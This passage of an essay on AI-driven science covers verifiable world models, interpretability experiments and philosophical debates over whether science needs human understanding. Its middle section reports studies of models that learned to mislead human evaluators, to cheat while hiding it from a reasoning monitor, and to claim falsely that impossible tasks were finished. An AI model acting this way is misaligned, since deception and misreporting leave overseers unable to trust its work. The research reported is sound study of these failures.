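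Such a model is hard to write for anything much more complicated than a pump. It has to cover every effect that matters for safety and should preferably err on the side of caution, which means forbidding some actions that would have been fine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct". Learning the model from data is easier, but the result may be as opaque as the AI it is supposed to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) therefore proposes that agents learn a predictive model and, as they go, build a symbolic summary of it that a verifier could analyse.

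Britain's research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show AI working in physical systems with mathematical safety guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning part and would build more general tools for mathematical assurance and auditing. It has since moved the planned applications from physical systems to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Software suits this approach better because much of what the model has to describe is itself code.

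### Readable and still wrong

All of these plans assume that people who can read something will notice what is wrong with it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see how much the formula added for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw only its prediction.

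In one study of apartment pricing, people who saw a clear formula with two inputs were the best at working out what it would predict. But people who saw a clear formula were worse at correcting its large mistakes. For example, the formula priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment much too high, and people who could see the formula gave estimates further from a sensible price than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted them from how odd the apartment was.

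The participants weren't property experts, and an expert with time to study the formula might do better. A readable model revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. Still, following a calculation is a different skill from noticing that it doesn't suit the case, and a display that helps with one can hinder the other.

Training a system to be readable can also make it less accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a language model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. People checking its solutions under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less optimized model. So the researchers set up a game between two models. A small verifier model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger prover model learned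 to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier and, in a "sneaky" role, incorrect solutions that also convinced it.

After several rounds, people could check the honest solutions more accurately, although the small model had been the only checker during training. But the game improved the accuracy of the solutions only about half as much as rewarding right answers alone. The sneaky solutions also became harder to catch. The method relies on knowing the right answers during training, and researchers don't have those for an open problem.

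When correct answers aren't known, developers often train models on human approval. Jiaxin Wen, who later led the April 2026 experiment, and colleagues studied the effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long stories or its solutions to programming problems. After training on approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. It had learned to select supporting evidence and build consistent arguments for false answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to run.

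Those models are old, and the evaluators had little time, but more recent work suggests that the underlying problem remains. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and a weaker model that read this reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the trained model eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues cite newer examples of misleading reports. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks, and in 29% of attempts it falsely said that it had finished.

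If a comprehensibility score depends on whether a reader approves of an explanation, a system can raise the score by making the explanation clearer or by making it more persuasive. The reader may not be able to tell which it has done.

### What other checks can do

Held-out tests don't depend on anyone's impression, and they worked well in the August experiment, where the agents never saw the extra benchmark. They work less well when a system can submit many times. If 150 equally good methods each have a typical measurement error of 2 points, the top scorer will look about 5 points better than it is. Researchers also can only hold out a test for a failure they have thought of. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

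Replicating the winning method on fresh data would remove most of the 5 points due to luck, and testing it on another model can show that a result was specific to the first one, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4. But replication won't reveal a faulty assumption that both runs share. It also requires a complete description of the method, which is one reason Chen and colleagues had a monitor reject papers with missing details.

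Formal checks give the strongest assurance, but only for the few questions people can state exactly. For example, the pump's proof is beyond dispute but wouldn't have helped the patient with failing kidneys.

AI reviewers can read everything, including thousands of papers that no person will open. They can also compare a description with the code line by line, which tired people do badly. But AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the systems they review. Some researchers hope to have AI systems debate a claim or break it into smaller questions that people can assess. Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of these questions will still be matters of judgement, and that existing schemes have no good way to combine uncertain, overlapping answers.

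These checks can't establish whether the test was the right one. The mathematics trick from April would have replicated. Rejecting it took a reviewer who understood the purpose of the question and could read what the agent had done.

Researchers could test how much readability helps by planting mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could prepare plain and technical versions of the same papers and compare how many errors people catch in each, the same measure used in the three-bathroom apartment experiment.

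## Does science still need human understanding if machines do it better?

One reason to want readable results from automated research is that they help people find mistakes. That reason might become much weaker if AI systems became better researchers than people. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. It can supply a vaccine for a new virus or a computer-checkable proof. Most people would use its answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. Whether anybody should still do science in such a world depends on what science is for.

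### Progress as understanding

We can investigate what science is for by asking what counts as scientific progress. The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when scientists gain knowledge. Dellsén argues in *Scientific Progress* (2016) that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world.

The two accounts disagree about some cases. Counting the grains of sand on a beach adds to knowledge, but even Bird, who came up with the example, agrees that it adds little to progress. Dellsén's example is Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein showed that moving molecules would push such particles around. But many physicists still doubted that molecules existed, and Einstein wrote that he knew too little about Brownian motion to say whether it was the movement he was predicting.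 So he arguably didn't know that the theory was true or that the phenomenon was real, yet the paper was plainly progress.

Bird could say that Einstein did gain some knowledge, namely that molecules would explain the jiggling if both were real. Dellsén replies that this kind of knowledge is too easy to get. Scholars in the 14th century believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds, and anyone with a false theory of why it does so would have had the same kind of knowledge. *Understanding and scientific progress* objects that Dellsén's examples are too unclear to show that understanding can grow without knowledge.

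Grasping something, in Dellsén's sense, requires being able to anticipate how it would behave if circumstances changed, so memorizing an explanation isn't enough. Henk de Regt also ties understanding to skill, arguing that scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as flying molecules can see at once that squeezing it should raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls more often. Angela Potochnik argues that science aims at understanding for limited human minds, which helps explain why scientists use simplified models they know to be false, such as gases whose molecules have no size.

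Dellsén is more generous to bare prediction than this might suggest. Someone who can reliably forecast storms from a barometer partly understands the weather, because the forecaster knows that the readings and the storms are connected somehow. Dellsén, in *The Noetic Approach*, measures understanding by how accurate and how complete a person's picture is of what depends on what. Christiaan Huygens's formula for a pendulum's period conveys a lot of it:

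T ≈ 2π√(L/g)

The period of a pendulum depends on its length *L* and the strength of gravity *g*. A pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, whatever its weight. By the same measure, a biologist who uses AlphaFold has a little understanding, since its success shows that a protein's shape depends on its sequence, but not how. The biologist could change the sequence and run the program again, but AlphaFold 3 handled such changes badly in the tests on altered binding sites.

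### Theories as tools

Instrumentalists think that theories are tools for prediction and don't need to be true. In 1543, Andreas Osiander wrote in an unsigned preface to Copernicus's book on the planets that its hypotheses needn't be true or even probable, so long as the calculations matched the observations. Bas van Fraassen holds a related but milder modern view, that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, whether or not they are right about the rest. An instrumentalist would have little reason to object to an opaque predictor that met this standard.

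In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), neuroscientists Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman accept that accurate predictions might be enough for engineering, but they want human understanding to remain a core goal of basic science. Many useful results start in engineering. *Starting at Go*, an essay on AlphaFold, points out that X-rays transformed medicine long before physicists could explain them with quantum mechanics.

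Reliabilists ask more narrowly when people are justified in relying on a result. Scientists constantly use colleagues' work that they can't check themselves. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the common view that this requires trusting someone who can be held accountable. But no one understands everything an opaque network learned in training, so there is nobody to trust in this way. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, responds with the example of AlphaFold 2, arguing that scientists can rely on it if trustworthy researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable for the task at hand. Durán (2025) accepts a broader range of evidence, including how people specify, code, use and maintain an algorithm.

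Testing can strongly support a result that nobody understands. If a predictor gets 300 randomly chosen cases right, people can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below 1%. (With an error rate of 1%, it would have only a 5% chance of getting all 300 right.) But this requires many similar cases. Biologists can compare AlphaFold with thousands of measured structures, whereas a new theory of gravity might be the only one its inventor ever produces. The error estimate also applies only to cases of the same kind, and the AI weather models did worst on weather unlike their training data. Ortmann's standard therefore suits routine predictions much better than new theories.

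### The bitter lesson

Another argument against asking for comprehensibility is that it may hold machines back. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that building in human knowledge helps at first but later impedes progress, while general methods, above all search and learning, keep improving as computing power gets cheaper. Chess researchers built human knowledge of the game into their programs, but the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

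Sutton's lesson is about what people put into a system, while comprehensibility is a condition on what comes out. A program could use no human ideas about planets and still spend all its computing power looking for a law people can read. But the condition rules out some answers. Sutton also thinks the world is endlessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent things like space and objects. Where he is right, the most accurate predictor may well be one that nobody can read.

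### Physics in reverse

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, think the bitter lesson helps explain a trend in physics. They divide its history into three broad stages. First, ancient astronomers such as the Maya predicted patterns like eclipses without laws. Then came formulas that fitted the data, like Kepler's laws, and finally theories built on principles, like relativity. The best-known AI contributions began at the second stage, with programs that find formulas, such as BACON, Eureqa and SINDy. They have since moved back to the first stage, with predictors such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast.

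According to Shalyt and colleagues, no AI has yet reached the third stage in physics by successfully using a new principle or inventing a new mathematical framework. Einstein built general relativity from principles of symmetry rather than from data on Mercury's orbit, and he looked for evidence only after finding a theory that satisfied those principles.

The trend they describe is mostly a change in which methods are prominent, and they say themselves that it reflects people's choices and incentives. People were already training accurate neural networks on medical records in the 1990s, and work on finding formulas has continued. Language-model agents now recover altered laws of physics from their own experiments. It would be safer to say that predictive models have had the bigger successes.

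Shalyt and colleagues also raise a doubt about their own position. Some AI discoveries might rest on new mathematics that AI systems can communicate to one another but can't explain to people, in which case trying to understand them might just slow progress. Shalyt and colleagues still want explicit theories that experiments can refute, but they don't expect to find a simple theory everywhere. Physicists can describe waves on water without following its molecules because waves are so much larger than molecules. In much of chemistry and biology the relevant scales are less clearly separated, and accurate predictions without an explanation may be the best anyone can get. Shalyt and colleagues leave open whether this is true of protein folding.

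Evans and Duede, in *After science* (2025), describe a wider change in which people's control over nature is starting to outpace their understanding of it. In the past, curiosity led people to seek understanding, and control often followed. If algorithms supply the control directly, Evans and Duede fear that people will lose some of the curiosity that leads them to new questions. So far, mathematicians have remained curious. They had no practical need to know where the AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came from, but they set about finding out.

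### A test for delegating research

Many arguments for human-led science depend on AI's present faults. Heidari and Mohseni instead assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but not that it shares human values. If their argument holds under that assumption, better models won't undermine it.

They argue that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding", in the service of human ends. No single person has to understand everything, but the understanding has to be spread among people, who must pass it on to the next generation. They give three reasons. The first is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The second is that people who understand a system can foresee and correct its failures. The third is collective self-determination. A society governs itself only if its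 members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

The instrumental reason is in slight tension with the assumption that AI is the better researcher. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 results, of which ten are wrong. Human reviewers catch eight of the ten but also reject about 50 (5%) of the correct results. Their check is worth having only if accepting a wrong result does at least six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Heidari and Mohseni answer that an AI with a better record might still fail in a new field or pursue aims of its own, and that ruling this out requires a check that doesn't depend wholly on AI. This is a good reason to keep some people able to check results, especially where mistakes would do serious harm, but a weaker reason to have people check everything.

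From these reasons they derive a test with two parts:

1. Hand a task to AI only if scientists, as a community, can still explain the results, defend them and argue against them without its help, and won't lose the skills this takes.
2. Leave judgements about which questions matter, and what findings mean for people, to humans who can be held accountable.

The second part applies even to an AI that could predict people's values perfectly. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty, the prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

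How much delegation to AI the test allows depends on where the understanding comes from. In a systematic review of a well-organized literature, it comes mainly from putting the findings together, so AI can find and sort the papers. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people being studied is the method, so replacing the researcher changes the research. Checking whether results reproduce is the easiest task to delegate, as long as people understand the work being checked. Students should do the skill-building parts themselves until they are competent. In one experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite, people who had AI help while learning a new programming library understood it less well afterwards and saved no significant time.

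Nobody can see whether a researcher formed an opinion before or after asking an AI, so Heidari and Mohseni would test whether researchers can defend their work without help. This could happen in an oral examination, a job talk or a reply to reviewers. In their own paper, Heidari discloses that the wording of the two-part test originated in suggestions from Claude, which also drafted several passages that she then edited. By their standard this is acceptable, as long as both of them can defend every claim.

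AI may still produce verified results faster than people can understand them. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the backlog:

- A paper reporting a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining such results, and institutions give credit for it.
- Researchers start with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect which questions people pursue or what findings mean for them.

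The labels would be easy to introduce, and reviewers could catch a false claim of understanding by asking the authors to explain the result. But a yes-or-no label is too crude for results that people only partly understand. In early December 2026, mathematicians could explain the overall plan of the Riemann proof but not its central step. A useful label would have to identify which parts people understand.

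### Lives lost to slower science

If AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human-led research would cause avoidable deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test determines what counts as understood, and that people can use a treatment before it passes that test. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still lack one for lithium, which treats bipolar disorder. They could likewise give patients a new treatment that passed its clinical trials, labelled as verified but not yet understood.

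Heidari and Mohseni add that using something nobody understands has its own drawback. Scurvy is a good example. Around 1800 the British navy nearly eliminated the disease by giving sailors lemon juice. Nobody knew about vitamin C, and many doctors credited the acid. In the 1860s the navy switched to lime juice, which is just as acidic but contains much less of the vitamin, and scurvy later returned on polar expeditions. A trial would have shown that lime juice was less effective, but nobody knew that the switch needed testing.

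The reply works well for treatments that somebody has already found, but less well for the search for new ones, because the test also requires people to understand the methods and interpret the results, which takes time. In urgent cases Heidari and Mohseni would let AI take over both jobs if the stakes are exceptional, a democratic process approves, researchers disclose what they have done, and explaining the results afterwards gets priority. But if an ordinary disease kills 100,000 people a year and human interpretation delays a cure by six months, 50,000 people die in the meantime. It isn't clear whether that would count as exceptional, and the democratic process would take time too. Heidari and Mohseni concede that some loss remains and argue that understanding is worth it. They don't estimate how many lives understanding would save, so they leave much of the objection unanswered.

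### Relying on experts

People depend on experts all the time, but Heidari and Mohseni see a difference between that and relying on AI, because someone in the community has the expert's understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. They can't do this if no human understands an AI's output.

Ortmann's argument answers part of this. The researchers who tested AlphaFold can be questioned and held to account for their tests. They can say how often it fails, though usually not why it failed on a particular protein. The failure rate may be all that matters to a biologist predicting thousands of structures, but someone deciding whether to act on a single new theory has no failure rate and needs to know the reasons behind the theory. The reply is therefore convincing for theories, but for well-tested predictors it depends on the claim that understanding is valuable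 in itself, which a reliabilist needn't accept.

### AI as a colleague

An AI that could explain and criticize scientific claims might count as a member of the scientific community. Its understanding would then be part of the community's understanding, even if no human shared it. Heidari and Mohseni point out that current systems can't be penalized the way members are and have no reputation at stake, but they accept that this could change. Their main reply is that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans have it.

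That reply nearly assumes its own conclusion. A government can benefit from an adviser's understanding without sharing it, and a trustworthy AI might serve people in the same way. But it is hard to know whether an AI is trustworthy, so the instrumental reason still applies. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would be weaker if people could verify that an AI shared their aims. The case for human understanding would then rest on its intrinsic value and on self-determination.

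Self-determination is the better of the two arguments for people who don't value understanding for itself, although most voters already decide on vaccination policy without knowing much immunology. They can do this because immunologists who disagree with a policy can say why in public, and other immunologists can answer them. If only AI systems understood the subject, voters could still choose between the systems' recommendations, but no human could tell them what was wrong with the reasoning.

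### Understanding that was lost before

Scientists have already given up a good deal of understanding. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. *Scientific slop*, a paper on AI and genomics, notes that modern geneticists don't read individual base pairs, just as astronomers don't grind lenses.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that in such cases the understanding usually passed to other people. A researcher who can't explain a statistical test can find a statistician who can. They add that earlier tools took over single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole cycle, including the criticism that would expose its mistakes. This difference is real, but it doesn't mean that people will stop understanding science, because AI can also help them learn.

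Whether people do learn may depend on who pays for it. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, warns that if an AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions may hire fewer students and buy more computing power, eventually leaving too few experts to correct the AI. Jeannot also compares opaque theories to the moves of a chess engine, which people trust because the engine wins, even when grandmasters can't explain them. Chess players have done well since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. There are far more grandmasters now, and they study with engines that beat them. But the same may not happen in science, because research funders mostly pay for results, while chess fans pay to watch humans play.
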